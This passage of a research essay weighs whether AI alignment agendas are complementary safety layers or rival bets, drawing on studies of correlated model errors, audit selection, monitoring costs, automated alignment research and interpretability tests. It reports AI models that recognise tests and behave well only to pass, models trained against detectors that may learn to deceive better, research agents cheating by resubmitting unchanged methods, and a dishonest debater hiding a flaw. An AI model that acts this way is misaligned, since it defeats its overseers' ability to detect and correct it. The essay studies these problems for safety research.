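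Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper had claimed only that the method's reliability might be lower than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence in life-critical systems, because the reliability these systems need is too high to measure.

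Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 different models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

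Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two launch conditions. The task was to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different tool did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

Majority voting still helped, cutting average failures from 387 per million for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, so the improvement over an ordinary program was much smaller. The worst group of three failed 419 times, the same as the number of joint failures within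 each programming language, so voting seems to have removed the programs' individual mistakes but not the one they shared.

The experiment also gives some support to choosing a single approach. None of the admitted programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so a manager who had picked Codex would have done better than the average group of three. But the manager could not have used the 200 entry tests to pick Codex, because every program in the experiment had passed them.

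### Language models that make the same mistakes

Scalable oversight often uses one AI to judge or criticise another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests when both were wrong. On one set, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

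Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so researchers have to correct for this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected match of 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they have made up half of the remaining distance to 100%:

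(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score to also account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Errors were more alike among the more capable models.

Shared mistakes can bias AI judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family as 67% correct. In weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, the stronger model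 gained more when the two made different mistakes. A project that used its best model for every role in oversight would therefore lose some of the benefit of having several roles.

Techniques can also be more alike than they sound. Goel and colleagues cite work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but later found that the two worked in much the same way. This example is closer to the question about agendas than any comparison between models, because people expected the two safeguards to cover each other's gaps.

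In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and used a compression program to measure the distance between models, since texts that share structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They corrected for simple differences in which characters the models used, then checked whether the remaining distance predicted shared errors on ten unrelated tests.

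Similarity on Tieman and Markou's measure predicted shared errors, but only weakly. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Zero would mean chance agreement, so even the most different models shared more errors than independent ones would. Differences in what the answers meant barely helped predict joint failure. A developer therefore cannot rely on a second checker just because it comes from another company or seems to say different things. Tieman and Markou have not yet shown that choosing models by their measure makes a combined system more reliable.

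Whether shared errors ruin a combination depends partly on how people combine the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Safety layers may do better if a single alarm is enough, despite the extra false alarms, because the other checkers could not then outvote a lone correct one.

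All this evidence applies most directly to scalable oversight, where two debaters may be copies of one model and an AI judge may have been trained on much of the same text. An interpretability probe reads a model's internal activity rather than relying on another model's judgment, so it may avoid some of these errors, unless a language model supplied its labels. A proof checker should be the least affected because it applies fixed rules of logic. But if developers use a language model to draft the specification, the specification may contain the same misconceptions.

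### How layers lose their independence in use

Safety layers that start out independent may not stay that way. Repeated auditing and retraining, as in the Bumpers strategy, can select a model whose faults the audits miss.

Suppose that half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, that aligned models always pass the audits, and that the audits catch 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer makes one attempt and gives up when the audits find a problem, it has a 5% chance of releasing a misaligned model. If it keeps trying until a model passes, the chance is 0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 9%. Now suppose that the audits are just as good but only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model. If the developer again keeps trying until a model passes, it will need about seven attempts on average, and the chance that the model it releases is misaligned is 0.095 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about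 66%.

The developer will not know what share of attempts succeed, but a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. A clean audit on the seventh try should therefore be much less reassuring than one on the first. The example also assumes that every attempt starts fresh. If researchers instead keep adjusting the same model until the warning signs disappear, they may remove the signs without removing the cause, and the result would be worse.

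Using several audits does not avoid the problem. If a developer releases only models that pass all five of its audits, any misaligned model it releases is one that all five missed. This is true even if the audits would fail independently on misaligned models picked at random. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that ordinary testing might remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the subtle ones that many programmers share. They gave each program in their experiment its own set of entry tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the faults that the programs had in common.

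One remedy is to hold an audit back during development and run it only on the finished model. Its result is then independent evidence, unlike the results of audits used during development. But this works only once, because if the audit finds a problem and the developer retrains the model until it passes, the new result is no longer independent.

Training a model on a detector's output can make the detector less reliable. Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training may teach models to deceive more effectively instead of making them honest. Suppose that 100 of a model's reports are dishonest and a detector flags 90 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, and the number of flagged reports falls to 9. There may be only 10 dishonest reports left, with the detector still catching 90% of them, or there may still be 100, with the detector now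 missing 91. To find out which, the developer would need another check that wasn't used in the training. Even that check might have become less reliable if it looks for the same internal pattern as the detector.

Layers can also weaken together as models change, even if nobody trains against them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people or automatic monitors were less able to tell what the model was doing from its visible behaviour and reasoning. The fall does not show that the model is misaligned, but it matters to more than one safeguard because OpenAI's automated investigators read a model's visible reasoning, and so may the staff who decide whether an alarm is real. Classifiers that read internal activity might hold up better, and a proved limit on network access should be unaffected. A project that wants layers for more capable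 models therefore has good reason to include some that still work when nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

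## How does each framing divide the budget?

Suppose a developer already uses method A to catch dangerous actions by its model, and A misses 10% of them. The developer can afford one more method. Method B also misses 10%, but it works much like A and misses 80% of the actions that A misses. Method C is cruder and misses 40%, but its misses are independent of A's.

If the developer wants to replace A, B is the better choice, because it misses 100 of 1,000 dangers while C misses 400. If the developer wants to add a second layer to A, C is better. A misses 100 of the 1,000 dangers. B misses 80 of those 100, so A and B together miss 8% of all dangers. C misses only 40 of them, so A and C together miss 4%.

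As a second layer, C catches 60 more dangers per 1,000 and B catches 20 more, so B would have to cost a third as much as C to be equally good value.

The value of a layer also depends on what the project already has. If C's misses are independent of the ones that A and B share, all three methods together miss 3.2% of dangers. Adding B to A and C therefore catches only 8 more dangers per 1,000.

### Cheap starts and early cuts

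In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for starting several designs and then narrowing them down was clearest when a project sought a large technical advance and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. RAND's summary of the paper adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Alignment research fits Nelson's two conditions well, but its early work may not be able to reduce the uncertainty that much.

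Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, explains the arithmetic with Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of being a good design; otherwise it is a poor one. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds *n* prototypes at once and finishes one, choosing a good design if it has one.

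The chance that all *n* prototypes are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ. The last column below adds $1 million for each month the Air Force waits.

| Prototypes | Chance that all are poor | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
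| 2 | 36% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 22% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 13% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | 8% | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million in later development. The third costs the same but saves only $7.2 million, so it is worth building only because it also saves about four months. Each later prototype also costs $10 million but removes less of the remaining risk. This pattern explains RAND's finding that extra paths are worth much less beyond three or four.

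The number depends, however, on what each trial costs. Making a compound is much cheaper than building an aircraft, and in 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and developed five of them further.

Scherer mainly criticises Nelson for leaving out the option of trying designs one after another. Suppose the Air Force builds one prototype, finishes it if it is good, and otherwise starts another, stopping at three. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. On these figures, working in sequence is cheaper overall if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A project that believes it is racing towards dangerous AI would put the cost of delay far higher, so it should start several agendas at once.

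Scherer finds that funding more paths is worthwhile when success would bring larger benefits and when any single approach is less likely to work. Both conditions are plausible for alignment. But the paths don't all have to start together. In one of his examples, every project costs the same and has a 5% chance of success, and the manager wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops as soon as one works. Nelson's fighter programme starts with many options and narrows them because the expensive work comes later. In Scherer's example, the cost comes from the number of projects, so it is better to start with a few and add more only after failures.

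Learning between projects also matters. It favours working in sequence if finishing one project improves the odds of the next, and working in parallel if teams can share ideas as they go. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* drew on studies of actual projects and found that managers can gather economic data for these choices, and that ignoring it is probably costly.

All these calculations assume that one success is enough. Scherer points out that the case for parallel work is stronger when successes differ and a second one still has value. A developer building layers is in this situation. It should not apply RAND's limit of three or four paths to all alignment research, because RAND calculated that limit for approaches that could replace one another.

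### When the contest gives little information

A contest is worth funding only if its result helps predict how the winner will perform in the conditions where it has to work. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares two ways of running a project when people don't know which factors matter. In selection, teams pursue several approaches independently and the manager keeps the best. In trial and error, one team changes its plans, and even its goals, as it learns.

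Their computer simulation represented a project as a search over rugged ground, where a team can improve by small steps and still get stuck on a minor peak. Trial and error did better than selection when there were unforeseeable factors and the team could not test its work in a realistic environment. Complexity normally justifies running more trials in parallel, but the best number of trials could fall when there were unforeseeable factors, because the manager learned less from each one.

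A serious problem with treating alignment agendas as rival bets is that a project can compare them only on today's models. If the results are a poor guide to future models, adding a sixth agenda won't help much. The project may do better to fund fewer agendas, each with enough money to change direction.

Choosing very different candidates can help too. *More Paths or More Contrast?* (Gans and Gius, 2026) analyses cases in which all the paths might fail for the same reason. Extra paths then partly repeat the same test, and under some conditions the best choice is exactly two sharply contrasting paths. For example, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all depend on the standard training pipeline. A team that doubts this pipeline can produce a safe model will probably learn more from pursuing one of them and a Scientist AI than from pursuing all three.

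An alignment project can divide its budget in stages. The economist Martin Weitzman criticised governments for a "crash program" mentality when they subsidised large research efforts. His *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, about liquid fuel made from coal, treats research funding as a series of decisions, each of which can draw on the results of the previous stage. An alignment project could divide a fifth of its money among agendas, look at the results and then divide the next fifth. It would still need to decide beforehand which results would justify cutting an agenda's funding.

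### Paying for layers

In a layered project, the next pound should go wherever it most reduces the number of dangers that the whole stack misses. This can favour different research from the work that most improves a single method. Suppose method B misses 100 dangers per 1,000, and A already catches 20 of them. If B's team fixes those 20, B's miss rate falls from 10% to 8%, which makes it the best single method of the three. But A and B together still miss the other 80, so the combination is no safer. Cruder work that caught 20 of those 80 would have been much more useful.

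The project can't spend this way unless it knows where the methods overlap, so it needs a separate budget for joint testing. If testers plant 100 dangers, they can easily see that B catches more than C when each is used alone, since B will miss about 10 and C about 40. But they need more than 100 to choose a second layer to add to A. Out of 100, A will miss only about 10, of which B might catch two and C six, and a gap that small could easily be luck. With 1,000 dangers, A will miss about 100, and the difference between B catching 20 and C catching 60 is clear.

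Joint testing also gets more expensive as the layers improve. If A missed only 1% of dangers, testers would need to plant about 10,000 to collect 100 misses. At an illustrative £500 per danger, the bill would rise from £500,000 to £5 million. Research teams have little reason to pay this from their own grants, since the result mainly shows how much they duplicate somebody else's work, so it makes more sense for the project to fund the testing centrally.

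Layers also cost money for as long as the system runs. OpenAI's monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20%, which varies substantially between kinds of work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The overhead applies only to the inference being monitored, meaning the computing a model does to produce output, not to OpenAI's total spending.

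The amount of monitored work can grow quickly. OpenAI required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them into safer environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which reduced the delay to that research.

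OpenAI limits the cost of monitoring by sending its automated investigators only what its classifiers flag, so the investigators never see the dangers that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers miss 10% of dangers and the investigators wrongly clear 10% of the dangers they receive, the two together miss 19%. The investigators reduce false alarms, but they don't add coverage the way C does for A. To get that coverage, a developer would have to run the second method on everything the first had passed as safe, which is nearly all activity. Checking a random 5% of it would be cheaper, but would catch at most about 5% of the dangers that the first method missed.

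The budgets below are invented examples of how a project might divide £100 million over five years. The layered project expects to spend £40 million a year on monitored inference, which it pays for separately, so a 20% monitoring overhead comes to £8 million a year.

| Spending over five years | Rival bets | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Early research on several candidates | £20m | £25m |
| Comparing candidates, or testing them jointly | £5m | £15m |
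| Developing what the project keeps | £65m | £20m |
| Running it | £10m | £40m |

If use of the model doubles after two years, the layered project's running costs rise from £40 million to £64 million. The project must find the extra £24 million, stop some monitoring, or limit use of the model. Rising use is less of a problem for the project with rival bets if its winner is a training method, which costs money mainly when the developer trains a new model. If the winner is a monitor, its running costs could be just as hard to control.

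### What the Manhattan Project did with its alternatives

The Manhattan Project began with rival bets and later combined several of them. When General Leslie Groves took charge in 1942, he asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the material each bomb would need. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. In a passage that Lenfle quotes, Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

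With so little to go on, the project's leaders were supporting five ways to produce bomb material in May 1942, each expected to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer. James Conant, a science administrator overseeing the work, warned that if they dropped some of the methods they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer's account suggests he was right to worry, because the perceived ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Centrifuges eventually became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium.

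Until 1944, most of the work on the atomic bomb was a race between methods. Electromagnetic separation competed with gaseous diffusion as a way to enrich uranium, and plutonium was a backup for uranium. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another. A small group worked on a backup, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core.

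In the spring of 1944, the Manhattan Project had a gun-type design for a uranium bomb, but no separation method had enriched uranium enough to use in it. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample made in a cyclotron. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. The project therefore had no working design for the plutonium it would soon have.

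Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested in June that thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had discarded at the start, could enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By April 1945 the project had settled on putting uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route to the bomb.

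Los Alamos gave up on the gun design for plutonium, kept it for uranium, and reorganised within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. In case the new measurements proved misleading, Oppenheimer made sure that for the next month the laboratory could restart the plutonium gun work without losing more than a month. Implosion worked in a test in July 1945.

Small teams can be very good value even when they seem to be losing. The implosion group had already made important discoveries when everyone else needed them. Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 only because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy, outside the project. Worryingly, a unified AI project might have no equivalent of the Navy. If it wants to be able to revive an agenda it has dropped, it will probably have to pay a small team to keep working on it.

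Lenfle also explains that the separation methods were easy to combine because each plant produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment, so one plant could use another's output with almost no other connection between them. Alignment techniques are rarely so easy to combine. A project that might later combine its rival bets should therefore budget early for making them compatible, for example by having every team work on the same model and record its results in a common format.

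The analogy is much weaker as evidence about safety. Engineers could measure the uranium's enrichment as it left each plant, so they would have noticed if one plant had added nothing to the work of the plant before it. They could also test a bomb in the desert. A developer can count the dangers that its safety layers catch but usually not the ones they all miss, and a second layer could duplicate the first for years without anyone noticing.

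The plutonium surprise has a close parallel in AI, because a small sample gave a misleading picture of the material the project would actually use, just as tests on a weaker model can mislead about a more capable one. But scientists detected the difference in reactor-made plutonium as soon as they measured it, whereas a more capable model might behave well because it recognised the test. The Manhattan Project also had full presidential support and almost unlimited resources, so its leaders could pursue both methods when they were unsure which was better, which few alignment budgets allow.

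### Where alignment money goes now

The Alignment Project, the fund run by Irving's institute, is the clearest recent example of spreading money widely. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a total of £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The UK government said the successful projects came from eight countries.

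By August 2026, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's fund, had reported awards of over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, with individual grants from £50,000 to £1 million. The projects include work on LawZero's Scientist AI, economists' research on rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford group's attempt to make the outcome of training more predictable. The published figures are not broken down by interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods, and many of the projects would be hard to put under any one of these.

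This is a sensible way to make cheap early bets, but Nelson's strategy also needs a second stage, in which a funder reviews the results and spends much more on the best candidates. The institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but it now says a similar programme this year is unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants, and some projects may get money from the companies and philanthropists that support the fund. Otherwise the fund will have identified promising ideas without financing their development.

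The fund doesn't seem to have chosen projects mainly as layers either. It assessed each application's relevance, feasibility, innovation and team strength, and whether people could act on the results. These criteria are reasonable for judging an individual proposal, but none measures whether it would catch problems that the other 59 would miss. The reviewers may have considered this when they chose the final list. Even if they did, grants of this size could not pay to run a monitoring system at a large AI company, and joint tests on the most capable models would need the companies' cooperation.

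Other programmes are much more concentrated. ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is more than twice the Alignment Project's total, so one large programme can outweigh 60 small grants in any count of funding by agenda. The sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so their ratio is not a reliable measure of how highly Britain values formal methods relative to other approaches.

Philanthropic funding was similar in scale to the grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the fund began. Irving has estimated that all alignment research to date amounts to a few thousand person-years, mostly on a handful of approaches. If he is right, the same amount of money could achieve more in a neglected approach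 than in a popular one, under either framing.

### Will automated research make more paths affordable?

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which could make trials cheaper and change how many approaches a project can afford to try. Scherer also finds that cheaper trials justify running more of them when approaches differ mainly in how valuable a success would be and a few successes are worth far more than the rest.

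In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could have with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after another five days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

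The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not used to develop it. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way and thinks the trial may have been too limited, but the result is a reason not to choose a winner from cheap experiments on small models.

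In a second study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce, including deception and giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared the results. Each test took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods reduced all ten problems, improved on the untrained model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

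The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. At those rates, five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. The $4 does not include the graphics processors, so the full saving is smaller. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

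Those 150 attempts were also much less varied than one might expect. The range of ideas stayed about the same or narrowed slightly as the agents worked. On the problem of giving way to users, Anthropic reports that 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own better answers. A project that paid for 150 such attempts would have tested one technique very thoroughly. In the April experiment, agents made much more progress when researchers gave each a different starting point, even a vague one. The August agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, but that experiment measured their scores, not whether their methods failed in different ways.

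A project that wants complementary layers should therefore give its automated researchers a different goal. It could collect the dangers that its present safeguards miss and reward the agents only for methods that catch them. Nobody seems to have tried this. The agents might learn the quirks of the collected examples, so some examples would have to be kept back for testing.

Agents also make progress most easily on problems that already have good automatic tests, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose the problems they did. They contrast these problems with scalable oversight, where people struggle to tell whether a result is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-check problems could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then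 trust a safety method that didn't work.

Automation may distort a contest between agendas. An agenda with clear benchmarks could improve rapidly using AI agents at $4 an hour, while one without clear benchmarks still needed people at $150 an hour. A manager comparing the two might drop the second because its progress was harder to measure. Agents can also cheat, which Chen and colleagues' monitor found in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

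Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. If that happens, much of a project's savings would do more good if spent on joint tests and human checks of the agents' work than on more candidates. Those tests and checks have not become cheaper nearly as fast as producing ideas has.

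## When has an agenda failed?

When an agenda produces disappointing results, the people running the project have to decide whether to keep funding it. People can agree on the results and still disagree on the decision, because a method can fall short in at least four ways, and which of these count as failure depends on whether agendas are seen as complementary layers or rival bets.

Suppose a laboratory builds a detector for sabotaged research reports. Tests might show that it can't tell sabotaged reports from honest ones, which would make it useless. It might catch 60% of the sabotaged reports, too few for it to be the only safeguard, though it could still be one of several. The reports it catches might all be ones a human reviewer was already catching. Or the reviewer might start skimming any report the detector has cleared, and miss more sabotage than before.

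| Finding | As a rival bet | As a layer |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do its own job | Failure | Failure |
| It works but cannot ensure safety alone | Failure | Not a failure |
| It works but catches nothing the others miss | Not a failure | Failure |
| It weakens another safeguard | Matters little if the project will drop the other one anyway | Failure, if it costs more protection than it adds |

These are findings about techniques. An agenda can survive the failure of several techniques if its researchers have a plausible next one.

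### Nanda's case for an unreliable method

Some people have hoped that interpretability would do much more than add a safety layer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). At present, developers can only find each one by trial and error.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that it probably won't reliably detect deception in a superintelligent system. The tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because they have no ground truth to compare against. A model may also contain a long tail of odd, half-learned rules that no simple explanation covers. Above all, finding signs of deception is much easier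 than proving there are none, and he doubts that anyone could say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

Interpretability fails as a bet on ruling out deception, according to Nanda, one of its leading researchers. He still wants to fund it because he thinks tests of a model's outward behaviour have equally deep problems, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that we need a portfolio of methods. For example, a detector that uses little compute could monitor the model's internal activity constantly and trigger a slower, more compute-intensive check whenever it fired. Dung and Mai cite his position as an example of the field's move away from looking for a single dependable solution.

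His argument holds only if interpretability tends to miss different things than the other methods do, which researchers have to test experimentally for each technique.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Nanda's team, recounts the best example in interpretability's favour, which comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with noticing a test, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate rose to roughly 8%. Behavioural testing alone would have given the model a clean result, so interpretability contributed something that testing lacked. However, the intervention itself may have caused some of the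 bad behaviour, a problem the essay calls a core difficulty of such work.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability when Google DeepMind tested how useful they were in practice. A sparse autoencoder is an extra neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and hope each one matches a concept people can recognise.

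In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these latents could help detect users with harmful intent. They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are learned from labelled examples. The researchers trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, including harmful requests that used new jailbreaks and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

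The linear probe coped better with the unfamiliar prompts than the sparse autoencoder did. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts ought to be less affected by accidental patterns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, the probe reached about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

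The linear probe clearly outperformed the latents, but interpretability as an agenda still did rather well, since a linear probe also reads a model's internal activity. The latents also helped improve the probe's training data. While inspecting them, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating the two sets of training prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them. They think they could plausibly have found the problem by simpler means, given more time.

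A detector that loses this comparison could still be useful as a safety layer, because it might catch what the probe misses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this more directly by combining sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. The autoencoders worked on the tasks tested, but adding them gave no consistent improvement over combining the simpler methods alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easy this was to miss, because promising gains kept appearing, then disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong baseline.

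Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept using them, mainly to explore models for things nobody has thought to look for. By the end of the year, its whole interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer entire models towards safety problems on which researchers can check their progress using today's models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

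### Newer evidence from 2026

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code. Misleading names for the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

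*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of such experiments and turned them into a prediction task. An AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held with agents from three companies, even after another model had searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

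The tools changed the agents' answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the relevant fact or misled the agents. Their outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For edits that did change behaviour, one tool's output explicitly included the cause only 0.6% of the time.

The result seems to show that the tools catch nothing new, but Karvonen and colleagues are careful about how far it generalises. They let the agents read the model's internal activity but not alter it, which excludes the kind of steering that worked on Sonnet 4.5. The task also covered only behaviour that people can explain by editing a prompt. Interpretability would be most valuable where editing a prompt can't check an explanation, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised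 a test without saying so. The result is a bad sign for those cases, but the study didn't test them directly.

People often defend unreliable tools by saying that they can still suggest ideas to verify. Anyone who makes this claim should check whether people could get the same ideas without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published examples from one of the tools. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool led researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the replies. Claude Opus could guess this cause, and the other three, from a description of the behaviour alone. However, four examples is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

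Sparse autoencoders still have basic problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial system with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. In November, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a repair that made the most important latents easier to explain on several models. On one small model, the score for how well an explanation predicted a latent's activity rose from 0.551, barely better than guessing, to 0.732. But using the repaired latents to classify text changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. The repair is progress for researchers who want readable latents, but it gives those who left in search of a better detector little reason to return.

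### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

The main theoretical threat to debate is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but neither debater can find it, because that would require factoring the number.

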